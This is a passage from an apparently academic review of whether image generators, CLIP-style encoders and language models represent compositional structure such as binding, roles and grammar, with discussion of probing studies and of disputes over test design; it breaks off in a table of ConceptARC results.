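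Their most surprising result is that chance can determine whether a model learns a general rule. They trained ten models to draw an arrow at a given angle, leaving a range of angles out of the training data. The models had the same design and data and differed only in their random seed. On the missing angles, four models were off by less than 2 degrees on average, three by 8 to 15 degrees and three by more than 30. Companies rarely train a large image generator more than once, so if chance matters as much for those models, a failure in one is weak evidence about what its architecture can learn.

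Small models can also fail because of wording. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, trained models on prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". The models learned the colours first, then the shapes, then which colour went with which shape, and finally the spatial relation. They ended up almost perfect. Some used T5, the kind of text encoder that Imagen has, and others used a random vector for each word and a marker for its position. Without the position markers, these models did much worse, because "red square above blue circle" and "blue circle above red square" became the same input.

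When the researchers added a meaningless filler word to the prompts, the accuracy of the model with T5 collapsed. The model had been getting both the relation and the object from a single word's vector, and T5 changes each word's vector depending on the words around it. The model could draw the scenes and follow the grammar of its training prompts, so the problem was in the mapping from wording to picture. A sceptic could still say that such a fragile mapping shows the model had learned one sentence pattern rather than the grammar. Wang and colleagues suggest that the text encoder may also be the bottleneck in large image generators, but their prompts used only two colours and three shapes.

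## What is represented inside image-and-text models

Researchers could find out why a filler word broke a small image generator because they knew which word's vector the model relied on. Larger models have too many parts to trace one at a time, so researchers often start with a probe, a small classifier that extracts one fact from a model's internal vectors.

Suppose we want to know whether CLIP's vector for a picture records the colour of the cube in it. We run CLIP on many pictures, keep the vectors, and train a probe to name the cube's colour from the vector alone. CLIP itself doesn't change. A linear probe has a list of weights $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$ for each colour $c$, and it picks the colour with the highest score

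$$w_c\cdot x+b_c$$

where $x$ is the picture's vector. If the probe is also right about new pictures, the vector must contain the cube's colour in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

This doesn't show that CLIP uses the information. The probe was trained on correct answers that CLIP never had, and CLIP's own comparison of pictures with captions may ignore whatever the probe found. The information may not even come from training. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) ran probes on an untrained version of CLIP, whose random weights scramble the input but don't erase it. The probes still identified objects 60% of the time from text vectors and 71% from image vectors, compared with 100% and 96% for the trained CLIP.

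A low score can also mislead, because the probe may be too simple. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much information about which coloured shapes are in a picture survives in a single summary vector from DINOv2, a vision network. A linear probe recovered 14% of that information, while a probe that could also multiply entries of the vector together recovered 45%. To find out whether a model uses information, researchers have to change that information inside the model and see whether the output changes, as they did with the small diffusion models.

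### Which colour goes with which shape

*Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP on computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. CLIP had to choose the right label from five.

- **One object.** The label for a blue cube is "blue cube", and the wrong labels are other combinations of colour and shape.
- **Two objects.** For a red cube beside a yellow sphere, "red cube" is right, and the wrong labels include "red sphere" and "yellow cube".
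- **Relations.** If "cube behind sphere" is right, the wrong labels include "sphere behind cube" and "cube in front of sphere".

Lewis and colleagues also replaced CLIP's text encoder with explicit rules for building a phrase's vector from word vectors. Three rules ignore word order: adding the vectors, multiplying them entry by entry, and mixing them by circular convolution. A "type-logical" rule treats an adjective as a matrix that transforms the noun's vector. A "role-filler" rule mixes each word's vector with a vector for its role, such as "adjective", and adds the results. They trained each rule on some labels and tested it on others. If "green cube" was held back for testing, for example, "green" and "cube" both still appeared in other training labels.

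| Method | One object | Two objects | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unchanged | 92.4% | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| CLIP, trained further | 78.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| CLIP, only word vectors retrained | 88.7% | 11.2% | 0.0% |
| Adding | 85.2% | 21.4% | 25.5% |
| Multiplying | 5.4% | 0.1% | 25.8% |
| Circular convolution | 4.1% | 0.3% | 25.0% |
| Type-logical | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Role-filler | 80.6% | 20.4% | 22.8% |

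CLIP's 31% accuracy on pictures of two objects is about what we'd expect if it recognised the colours and shapes but not which colour went with which shape. Three of the five labels name a colour and a shape that are both in the picture, so such a model would have to guess among those three and would be right a third of the time.

The 0% on relations looks worse than it is, because it probably reflects a fixed preference for one caption. The held-back pictures all showed a cylinder in front of a cube, and the right label was either "cylinder in front of cube" or "cube behind cylinder". Exactly half of CLIP's errors swapped the shapes, and the other half reversed the relation. This would happen if CLIP chose the same wrong label for every picture. On the larger set of training pictures, unchanged CLIP scored 27%.

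Lewis and colleagues conclude that CLIP has major limitations in how it represents the visual world. But some of the rules would have failed even with perfect picture vectors. If a phrase's vector is a sum, its match with a picture is a colour score plus a shape score (ignoring a small adjustment for the vectors' lengths). It follows that

$$s(\text{red cube})+s(\text{yellow sphere})=s(\text{red sphere})+s(\text{yellow cube})$$

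because both sides add up the same four numbers. The two right labels can't both beat the two wrong ones. This applies to the role-filler rule as well as to plain adding, since it never combines "red" with "cube" directly. Multiplying and the type-logical rule do combine them, and they got 87% and 99% on the training labels for two objects, but almost nothing on the held-back labels. They had only 14 labels to learn from, so they may have memorised those instead of finding a general rule.

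### Information that the comparison loses

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* by examining CLIP's picture and text vectors separately. They trained linear probes to name the colour of a particular object in a two-object scene. They also had CLIP choose between the right caption and one with the colours swapped.

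| | Probe on image vectors | Probe on text vectors | CLIP chooses the right caption | After linear correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | 96% | 100% | 58% | 95% |
| Coloured animals | 95% | 100% | 50% | 94% |

So each vector contains the pairing of colours and objects, but CLIP's comparison of the vectors hardly reflects it. Koishigarina and colleagues compare the probes with a guessing rate of 12%, for eight colours. A fairer baseline for the shapes is about 56%, because a vector that only listed the two colours would let a probe guess right half the time when the colours differed and every time when they matched. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to list the colours without linking them to objects, and probes on these scored 66% for images and 85% for text. CLIP's image result is well above both 56% and 66%, but its 100% for text is less impressive against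 a baseline of 85%.

The paper's best evidence that training matters comes from a search task, in which a linear classifier had to detect whether a picture full of green spheres and red cubes also contained one red sphere. A list of the colours and shapes present would be the same either way. A classifier using CLIP's image vectors was right over 80% of the time in pictures with up to 35 objects, while one using vectors from an untrained CLIP stayed at chance.

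The linear correction multiplies each text vector $t$ by a matrix $A$ before comparing it with the image vector $i$, so the score changes from $i\cdot t$ to $i\cdot(At)$. The matrix contains about 590,000 numbers, compared with 428 million in CLIP, and is the only part that changes in training. It can't restore information missing from the vectors, so its success confirms that both the image and text vectors contained the pairing. Before the correction, the image and text probes for the coloured shapes used quite different directions, with a cosine of 0.20 between their weights. The correction raised the cosine to 0.75.

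The correction also helped on tests with real photographs, raising CLIP's score on ARO's relations from 63% to 82%. This is weaker evidence because the training used captions with shuffled words, and the matrix could have learned simply to mark down captions that sound wrong. Without shuffled captions in training, the score was 59%. The tests with coloured shapes don't have this problem, since "red cube and blue sphere" sounds as natural as "blue cube and red sphere".

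Koishigarina and colleagues also criticise how Lewis's group tested scenes with two objects, because each label named only one of them. For a yellow sphere and a red cube, the wrong label "yellow cube" mentions something from both objects, and CLIP's training favours captions that cover the whole picture. The criticism is fair, but CLIP still scored near chance with captions that named both objects.

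### Familiar objects and new ones

More importantly, the two groups held back different data from training. Lewis and colleagues tested their rules on coloured shapes that were missing from training, and a probe can't learn to answer "red" for cubes if it has never seen a red cube. Koishigarina and colleagues tested theirs on new pairs of objects, but each object had normally appeared in training in other pairs.

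Uselis and colleagues, the same three researchers, examined this difference directly. They found that CLIP's vector for a scene is roughly the sum of a vector for each object:

$$f(\text{scene})\approx u_{\text{red cube}}+u_{\text{blue sphere}}$$

Subtracting the vector for a red cube from a scene's vector and adding the one for a green cube produced a vector that behaved like that of the edited scene. This explains why probes succeed.

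They then trained a small network to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from a list of the objects' colours and shapes, and tested it on objects it hadn't seen. Probes on the predicted vectors could usually recover the colours and shapes, but when the predictions were of image vectors, the probes never identified the whole objects more than 20% of the time. CLIP apparently has something like a separate entry for each familiar object and no simple rule for joining any colour to any shape, which resembles Fodor and Pylyshyn's phrase book. A different kind of predictor might have found a rule, but the two others they tried had similar trouble.

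Dual encoders can do better. When Uselis and colleagues trained small ones from scratch on artificial scenes, the models learned to recognise objects missing from training. With 400 possible objects, they needed to see about half. With 125,000, accuracy jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share they saw rose from 30% to 40%. The successful models' vectors closely fitted a formula that multiplies the vectors for an object's properties as well as adding them, as we would expect from the equation above. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) argues from geometry that, under certain conditions, a space like CLIP's must confuse different pairings. If that is right, some dual encoders don't meet those conditions.

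### What the text vector leaves out

Naming one of eight colours is a much easier test than recovering a whole sentence. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, trained a language model to rebuild captions from the single vector an encoder produces for each one. They tested it on thousands of prompts with randomly matched nouns, such as "a crab lifting a rhino", so the language model couldn't easily guess the answer.

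Captions rebuilt from the vectors of a small version of CLIP matched the originals exactly 13% of the time, and those from a larger version 29%. Sentence-BERT, an encoder trained only on text, reached 42%, and an encoder trained specifically for this task reached 93%. So a single vector can hold enough information to rebuild most of these captions, but CLIP's training doesn't produce vectors that do.

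For the larger CLIP, recovery depended on the type of prompt.

| Type of prompt | Rebuilt exactly |
|---|---|
| "an orange cat" | 82% |
| "a cat and a dog" | 48% |
| "a cat chasing a dog" | 37% |
| "an orange cat and a brown dog" | 24% |
| "a cat to the left of a dog" | 18% |

The score for "a cat and a dog" shows that much of the loss is unrelated to roles or binding. Exact matching also counts harmless changes of wording as errors, and the model that rebuilds the text may favour familiar sentences. The low scores are therefore compatible with the perfect scores of Koishigarina and colleagues' text probes, which covered a few objects, eight colours and one sentence pattern.

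Kamath and colleagues also tested whether this loss of information affects matching. They used pairs of photographs whose captions differed by one word, and tried to rebuild both captions from CLIP's text vectors. When at least one caption couldn't be rebuilt, CLIP chose the wrong photograph for at least one caption in 96% of cases. When both could be rebuilt, it still did so in 59%. They conclude that a recoverable caption is necessary but not sufficient for a correct match. "Necessary" is slightly too strong, because CLIP matched both captions correctly in the other 4% of cases where rebuilding failed. But the 59% supports Koishigarina and colleagues' view that information can be in the text vector without affecting the match.

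### Encoders that training cannot tell apart

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens*, offer a mathematical explanation of why CLIP's training doesn't fix this. They write the training goal, for unlimited data, as minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-g(X)\rVert - H(f(x)) - H(g(X))$$

Here $f(x)$ is the picture's vector and $g(X)$ is its caption's vector. The first term is the average distance between the two, and $H$ measures how spread out the vectors are. Chen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the best encoders keep what the picture and caption have in common.

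More than one text encoder can provably reach the optimum of the training goal. One distinguishes all the captions that it should. Another, called pseudo-optimal, does equally well on the training goal but confuses some captions with different meanings. For example, "a white cat and a black dog play" means the same as "a black dog and a white cat play", so a good encoder can give them the same vector. A pseudo-optimal encoder also gives that vector to "a white dog and a black cat play". It can also treat "the grass on a horse" like "a horse on the grass" and "the grass under a horse", or fail to distinguish "flowers" from "no flowers".

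An encoder can keep confusing two captions if doing so doesn't affect its training score, as when a caption and its reversed version rarely appear in the same batch.

The theorems show which encoders the training goal permits, but not which one a real training run will produce. They also treat text as continuous, although words are discrete. As evidence that pseudo-optimal encoders occur, Chen and colleagues measured how easily a classifier could separate the vectors of true captions from those of swapped ones. The score was 1.06 without training on altered captions and 1.91 with it. As this measure is usually defined, 0 means inseparable and 2 means perfectly separable, so 1.06 means the classifier was right about three-quarters of the time. Even without that training, then, the text vectors contained some information about the swaps, which again suggests that CLIP has some information it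 doesn't use well.

### Whether the link is part of understanding

If CLIP has two sound representations and a faulty link between them, it is the clearest case of a brittle mapping so far. Marcus would presumably reply, as he did about Imagen, that the link is part of understanding language.

His reply is stronger for CLIP than for Imagen, which could draw the unusual scene from at least one wording. CLIP relates words to pictures only by comparing vectors, and paraphrases barely improved its score on Winoground. It's also unclear how much a text vector shows without that link to pictures. The vectors for "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere" may differ only because the words are in a different order, which would make a random network's vectors differ too.

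The search task shows that CLIP's vision network learned to represent a red sphere as more than red and a sphere. But Uselis and colleagues' findings suggest that this ability does not extend to unfamiliar objects. If so, CLIP has a mapping problem for objects like those in its training data, and for other objects it may also fail to represent how their properties combine.

A direct test would be to train the linear correction on scenes without red cubes, then check whether it works for red cubes. If it does, one general link was missing, and "brittle mapping" is a good description. If it works only for objects in the training scenes, the matrix is learning what individual phrases refer to, one at a time.

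### Position as an index in multimodal language models

A multimodal language model receives a vector for each patch of a picture, so it doesn't have to rely on a single vector for the whole picture. This probably helps a great deal. For pictures with 18 coloured shapes, Huang and colleagues recovered 92% of the information about which objects were present from DINOv2's patch vectors, but at most 49% from its summary vector.

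Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, tested whether Qwen2-VL-7B uses such information. They showed it four coloured shapes in a grid and had it complete a sentence about the colour of one of them. The model's middle layers compute that shape's position, and later layers use the position to retrieve the colour of whatever shape is there.

To check this, they swapped the position signals of two objects inside the network without changing the picture. The model then gave the other object's colour. The swap was 93% to 99% effective, depending on the pair of positions, but far less effective in layers before those that retrieve the colour. This is much stronger evidence than a probe provides, because changing the information changed the answer in the predicted way.

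*What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) attributes binding errors in image-and-text models to the lack of an explicit step for selecting a location. But Qwen2-VL seems to have learned such a step without anyone building it in. An index that works for any object also resembles the reusable parts that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought neural networks lacked.

Assouel and colleagues report that binding errors arise when this mechanism fails, and that correcting its output can restore the right answer. *Who Says What* (2026) found a similar weakness in models that process video with sound, where most of the difficulty came from selecting the index of the relevant entity. Ordinary accuracy scores don't distinguish binding errors from other mistakes. As *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out, they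 mark a model wrong whether it gives the colour of a neighbouring person's shirt or a colour found nowhere in the picture, though the causes probably differ.

These experiments mostly concern colours and places. An index for where the horse is doesn't encode whether the horse is the rider, so a model would need something more to represent roles.

### Where image generators process grammar

Image generators may depend less on their text encoders than people have assumed. In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) removed the context from the word vectors in Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2 by replacing each word's vector with an average of its vectors from unrelated sentences where the word occurred in the same position. The vector for "white" in "a white box on a black box" then encoded the word and its position, but nothing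 about boxes.

An AI judge rated the pictures about as good as those made with the original vectors, even for prompts that involved binding, counting or spatial relations. The models could also distinguish "a white box on a black box" from "a black box on a white box". So the drawing network can work out at least some grammar by itself from the words and their order.

Spingarn and colleagues conclude that these models often don't use the richer information from the text encoder. Their experiment doesn't quite show this, because a network that can work without the information may still use it when it's there. The encoder does seem to matter in some systems. *CCG Diffusion* (2026) added placement instructions to prompts, and this helped with colours about three times as much in Sana, whose text encoder is a language model, as in a version of Stable Diffusion that uses CLIP.

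If the drawing network parses the prompt's grammar, these models don't read the prompt and link it to the picture in separate stages. A fault in that network could then be a failure to understand the prompt, even when a probe of the text encoder's output finds all the information the network needs.

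## Text-only tests repeated in another form

A text-only test has no pictures, so bad drawing or a poor link between words and images can't explain a failure. But the way a researcher asks for the answer can still lower the score. In several disputes about language models, one team reported a result, and another changed the test and got a different one. How much the new result shows depends on whether the change removed an obstacle, added one, or gave away part of the answer.

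### Asking about grammar and measuring it

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, tested ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-3, davinci2 and davinci3, on 80 English sentences. They classed half of the sentences as ungrammatical, such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which has its adverbs in the wrong order. They asked each model ten times whether each sentence was grammatically correct. All three models were right less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and 80 people who judged the same sentences did much better.

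The models also tended to answer "yes". Exactly half of the sentences were grammatical, so we can calculate from the published figures how often each model accepted grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

| Model | Accuracy | Grammatical sentences accepted | Ungrammatical sentences accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 59% | 69% | 51% |
| davinci3 | 56% | 95% | 84% |
| ChatGPT | 57% | 82% | 68% |

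All three models accepted grammatical sentences somewhat more often than ungrammatical ones, even though davinci3 accepted almost everything. Similarly, in the Winoground results, a general preference for one caption hid some sensitivity to the right pairing.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, objected that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatically correct also tests whether it knows what "grammatically correct" means. They instead paired each sentence with a version that differed only in the grammatical feature at issue, and checked which one the model gave a higher probability. On these minimal pairs, davinci2 and davinci3 scored at or near 100% for every kind of sentence except those with clauses nested inside one another. People had also done badly on those, judging 47.1% of them correctly.

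The models also received the exact instructions given to people, which were to answer with a C or an N. The older models stayed near chance, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people. The sentences had been online for some time by then, so they may have been in the newer models' training data.

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected in *Reply to Hu et al* that this applied different standards to people and models, because people judged one sentence at a time but the new test compared two. They argued that if probability reflected grammaticality, grammatical sentences should fall above some cut-off and ungrammatical ones below it. The best cut-off they found classified only 60% of the sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3.

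*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) explains why even a model that knew the grammar well might have no such cut-off. A sentence's probability depends on how often people want to express its message, as well as on its grammar. GPT-2, for example, gives the correct "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the incorrect "The moon emerge", because people seldom talk about several moons.

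A simplified version of their argument shows why pairs help. Let $P(m)$ be the probability that someone wants to express message $m$, $\epsilon$ the chance of a grammatical error, and $K$ the number of different errors that they could make. Then

$$P(\text{correct sentence})\approx P(m)(1-\epsilon),\qquad P(\text{sentence with one given error})\approx P(m)(1-\epsilon)\frac{\epsilon}{K}$$

Dividing the probability of the correct sentence by that of the faulty one gives $K/\epsilon$, and the probability of the message cancels. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and $K$ is 100, the correct sentence is 10,000 times as likely as the faulty one. But a correct sentence would still be less likely than a faulty one if its message were a million times rarer.

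They tested this on GPT-2 and a much larger model, Llama-3-70B. The models scored the grammatical sentence higher in about 80% of minimal pairs. When the researchers pooled all the sentences, a random grammatical one scored higher than a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time with each of five scoring formulas.

I think this refutes the argument about cut-offs, but Leivada and colleagues are still right that people can judge a single sentence and that davinci2 and davinci3 could not do so reliably.

 

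The two results are consistent if those models distinguished good sentences from bad ones but couldn't use that distinction to answer a question, which would be a brittle mapping. But the evidence concerns only the form of sentences. A model could pass many of the pairs by learning which short word sequences are common, without working out what any sentence means.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, avoid the complaint about unequal standards by using sentence pairs in both versions of the test. One pair was "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs." In one version, they asked the model which sentence was more grammatical and had it answer 1 or 2. In the other, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. They tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none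 of which had extra training to follow instructions.

Comparing probabilities generally gave better results than asking the model directly, and the gap tended to shrink as models got larger. We would expect this if answering the question is a separate skill that small models lack. The trend for grammar only just reached statistical significance, and two of the five model families hardly showed it. Those two did little better than chance at any size when asked directly.

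### Nested clauses

Another dispute about grammar depended on how much help people and models had received. Millière and Rathkopf describe a 2022 experiment in which Lakretz and colleagues tested whether models could match verbs to subjects across nested clauses. In a sentence such as "The dogs that the farmer near the fences owns are barking", "owns" has to agree with "farmer" despite the nearby "fences", and "are" with "dogs". People did better than the models.

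Lampinen pointed out in 2023 that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen only the test sentences. When he put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better. They also did well on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had been tested on.

A few example sentences could hardly teach a network how English verbs agree across clauses, so the models must have learned most of that in training. The examples probably showed them what kind of continuation the test required, rather than teaching them the answer. By the standard suggested earlier for interventions, this is fairly good evidence of an existing ability, because the examples added little information.

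It's less clear what the comparison shows about people, because their training may have taught them to handle sentences they would otherwise have got wrong. The 47.1% in the grammar dispute came from people without practice, but only ten people judged those sentences and their task was different. A fuller comparison would test both people and models with and without examples.

### Letter strings in a new alphabet

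The dispute about analogies began in 2023, when Webb and colleagues reported that language models could match or beat the average person on several kinds of new analogy puzzle. In one kind, the solver sees ABC change to ABE and has to change MNO in the same way. The last letter moves two places along the alphabet, so the answer is MNQ.

Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet. If the new order begins B, K, A, T, R, M and BKA changes to BKR, then KAT should change to KAM, because R is two places after A and M is two places after T. The models did worse on these puzzles, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

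Webb and colleagues replied in 2024 that the new puzzles also test counting. To find the letter two places after T, a model has to work out positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models do unreliably without a tool such as a Python interpreter. Millière and Rathkopf find this plausible. They note that people also have to keep track of steps along the alphabet, but can look back at the printed list. This difference may be smaller than it sounds, because the list also stays in the model's prompt.

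Trouble with counting is an auxiliary factor if the question is whether a model can notice that two changes are alike. But it is relevant if the question is whether the model has a general concept of "the next one in the order", because that concept should apply to any order. A model that can find successors only in the ordinary alphabet may have memorised them, like the entries in Fodor and Pylyshyn's phrase book.

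The counting explanation is testable. A model that fails because of counting should also fail when asked which letter comes two places after T. It should do well on shuffled puzzles that don't depend on position, such as removing a repeated letter. Its scores on the original puzzles should recover if it has a reliable way to look up positions.

Hu and Frank changed a different part of the test, using another of Webb and colleagues' puzzles.

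| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 5 9 3 | 8 9 2 | 1 9 7 |
| 8 4 7 | 1 4 3 | 5 4 2 |
| 1 2 2 | 5 2 7 | ? |

The middle digit stays the same along each row, and the first and last digits each come from a fixed set of three, so the missing entry is 8 2 3. Models generally did better when the researchers compared the probabilities of several possible answers than when the models had to write the answer, and this gap was larger for smaller models.

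Luck may explain part of that result. A model that can't do the task will sometimes favour the right option from a short list, but it will almost never write the right three digits. This alone would produce a gap between weak models' scores on the two versions. The grammar test doesn't have this problem, since guessing would score 50% in both versions.

### Questions about who did what

Sceptics have also tested models on meaning instead of grammar. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023) accepted for the sake of argument that judging grammar might be an unfair task. They asked models questions about the meaning of short texts instead, a task much closer to what chatbots are for. For example, they gave models the text "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and asked whether Mary deceived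 Lucy.

This test comes closer than the other text-only tests to the problem of the horse and the astronaut. The model has to work out who did what to whom, including when a passive verb reverses the usual order. But John, Mary and Lucy are interchangeable, so if a model mixes up their roles, the cause can't be a bias towards a familiar scene.

The researchers asked seven models 40 such questions, three times with no limit on the answer's length and three times requesting a one-word answer. They also tested 400 people. Overall, the models' accuracy was no better than chance. GPT-4 did best, at 83%, which is about what a model would score if it knew two-thirds of the answers and guessed the rest. Llama 2 and Falcon each got 66%, and Google's Bard did worse than chance.

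The published statistical estimates can be converted into the chance of a correct answer on a typical question.

| | Any length | One word |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 95% |
| Models | 44% | 69% |

Asking for a one-word answer made almost no difference to people but a large difference to models. Longer answers often contained contradictions or irrelevant remarks, and in the one-word version the researchers scored only the first relevant part of each answer. So the format accounts for some of the failure, but even with the easier format, the models were still far behind people.

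Another complication is that the expected answer to half of the questions is "no", although the text doesn't rule out "yes". For example, one text reads "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly", and the question is whether Molly was kissed. Someone could have kissed her without the text mentioning it, but people usually assume that such a text mentions everything relevant. A model that replied "the text doesn't say" would have understood the grammar. The researchers counted long answers as correct if they contained no clear error, so it's hard to tell how much this complication affected the scores.

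Neither caution about unstated facts nor the request for a one-word answer explains the errors on questions whose answer is "yes". Given the sentence that John "read to himself, Anthony and Franck", Google's Gemini responded that it was impossible to tell whether Franck had been read to without more information, such as what John was reading, although the sentence gives the answer directly.

Dentella and colleagues also argue that even the best model did worse than the best people, because 51 of the 400 people made no mistakes and GPT-4 made some. This comparison is unfair because it picks the most successful eighth of a large group. Comparing GPT-4 with a typical person is fairer, and the person still did much better.

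They conclude that the models may lack an operation for combining grammar and meaning. The weaker models' results fit that explanation well. GPT-4's 83% fits better with an unreliable ability, because a model that couldn't work out roles would have had trouble getting so many right. The tests all ran between December 2023 and February 2024, so they don't show how the models of late 2026 would do. A rerun would need only 40 questions, and it should report results for the "yes" and "no" questions separately.

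### Language puzzles for o3

Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025) tested a newer system, o3-mini-high, on 26 prompts in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*. The system is a small version of OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering. Marcus co-authored this paper and the study with the comprehension questions. The first seven prompts caused few problems, and most of the criticism concerns the other 19.

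When the researchers asked o3 for an unambiguously ungrammatical sentence, it wrote one that was strange but grammatical. For another request, it offered "Who did who see?" as a violation, although people can properly ask that question. It also accepted "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts glarts", a string of invented words that has one word too many to be a sentence.

Other results are harder to interpret. The researchers asked o3 to assess 16 sentences, and it correctly rejected all 11 ungrammatical ones. It also rejected three of the five grammatical ones, including "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul". That sentence is acceptable if Saul is a prize, such as a pet or a robot, but many people would probably reject it too. In a separate test, o3 rated only one of ten borderline sentences "partially acceptable".

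Murphy and colleagues' evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that deep learning is "hitting a wall with respect to compositionality". They wrote the prompts themselves, tested many of the problems with only one example, and acknowledge that they have no human scores for comparison. They did run the prompts three more times and got similar results, so the failures weren't due to chance. But most of the prompts ask o3 to judge or construct unusual sentences rather than understand what someone has said.

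In reply, Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, calls it absurd to argue from o3's failure to draw a sentence's grammatical structure as a tree, because his five-year-old uses language very well and can't draw such a tree either. Murphy and colleagues also acknowledge that drawing may have been the problem. Lupyan's objection holds for that prompt, but it doesn't explain why o3 accepted the extra "glarts".

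Lupyan also reports an informal experiment with GPT-5 that bears on Murphy and colleagues' claim that o3 can't separate meaning from structure. People and GPT-5 each tried to write sentences that were grammatical but as meaningless as possible, such as "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins". Human raters found the two sets about equally meaningless, so GPT-5 could keep the grammar while removing the meaning. Murphy and colleagues' test differed in that it asked o3 to break the grammar, and no one seems to have systematically rerun that test on the models of 2026.

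### When people make the same mistake

Lupyan and Alexander each use a five-year-old to make different arguments. Lupyan's child can use language without being able to describe it. Alexander tested a five-year-old on Marcus's questions, and the child did only a little better than GPT-3 (73% against 63%). Alexander therefore doubted that such errors reveal a missing component.

We have other evidence of what both children can do. Anyone who spends a day with a five-year-old will see the child follow hundreds of new sentences, so a wrong answer on a test is weak evidence that the child doesn't understand. For a model, we need similar evidence of ordinary use. Lupyan's principle that use is what matters makes the questions about John, Mary and Lucy more important, because they test use directly.

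Alexander also drew on the Soviet psychologist Luria's interviews with Uzbek peasants. Luria told one man that bears are white wherever there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya. He then asked what colour the bears there were. The man replied that he had seen only black bears and did not "talk of what I have not seen". Alexander took answers like this to suggest that people build the ability for abstract logic from simpler abilities, with help from their culture, rather than being born with it.

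The man also said that if an old man had seen a white bear there and told him about it, the old man could be believed. He seems to have been able to reason about an imagined case, but unwilling to answer from Luria's general statement alone. He may instead have failed the test because he had a different idea of what the question called for.

In another exchange, Luria said that there were no camels in Germany and asked whether a particular German city had any. The peasant answered that if it was a large city, it should have camels. Like an image generator that draws the astronaut on top, he gave the answer that fitted his experience instead of the one that followed from the words. Few people would conclude that he couldn't understand "there are no camels in Germany", so letting expectations override a clear sentence doesn't by itself prove that someone can't combine its words.

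But the comparison excuses a model only if there is reason to think the causes are alike. People have trouble with deeply nested sentences at least partly because they can't hold all the unfinished clauses in memory. A language model has access to the whole sentence. If it makes the same mistake, it may have learned too little from such rare sentences or picked up people's errors from their writing.

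One way to test whether a model and a person make the same mistake for the same reason is to see whether the same help corrects it. o3 accepted "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", which has three subjects but only two verbs. People often miss this on a first reading, but with time and a pencil they can match each subject to a verb and find that one is missing. o3 had time to reason at length and still didn't find the problem, so human memory limits don't explain its mistake, even though it looks like a human one.

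Extra processing helps in other cases. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal steps before answering. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was "too big". It favoured "jars" after a few steps but switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. This is only one example, but the network and the wording were the same both times.

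Another way is to check whether people and models find the same items difficult. They can have the same average score while failing on different questions, so we can learn little about causes from the 73% and 63%. In their 2024 grammar study, Hu and colleagues compared individual items and found that the lower the probability a model gave a sentence relative to its partner, the less likely people were to accept it, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for the two models. This is suggestive, but the correlations covered both grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Anything that separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences would produce a correlation, even if people and models disagreed about which sentences within each group were hardest. A better test would calculate the correlation within each group.

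## Comparing the rule a model states with what it does

Researchers can test whether a language model understands a concept by asking it to state the concept, as a definition or a rule, and also to apply it, then marking the two answers separately. A teacher does something similar when a pupil gets a long division wrong and the teacher asks how long division works. A correct explanation suggests a slip, while a confused one suggests that the pupil never learned the method. If a model applies a concept correctly but states the rule wrongly, its score on the application probably overstates its understanding. If it states the rule correctly but applies it wrongly, the result is harder to interpret, and two teams have drawn nearly opposite conclusions from it.

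### Rules for grid puzzles

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used ConceptARC, a collection of 480 puzzles, with 30 for each of 16 simple concepts such as inside and outside. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid.

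The researchers tested three models that reason before answering: o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The models received the grids either as images or as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 standing for each colour. Each model had to return the finished grid and state its rule in words. The researchers compared these answers with grids and rules that people had produced in an earlier study, where they saw the puzzles as pictures.

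| | Text | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
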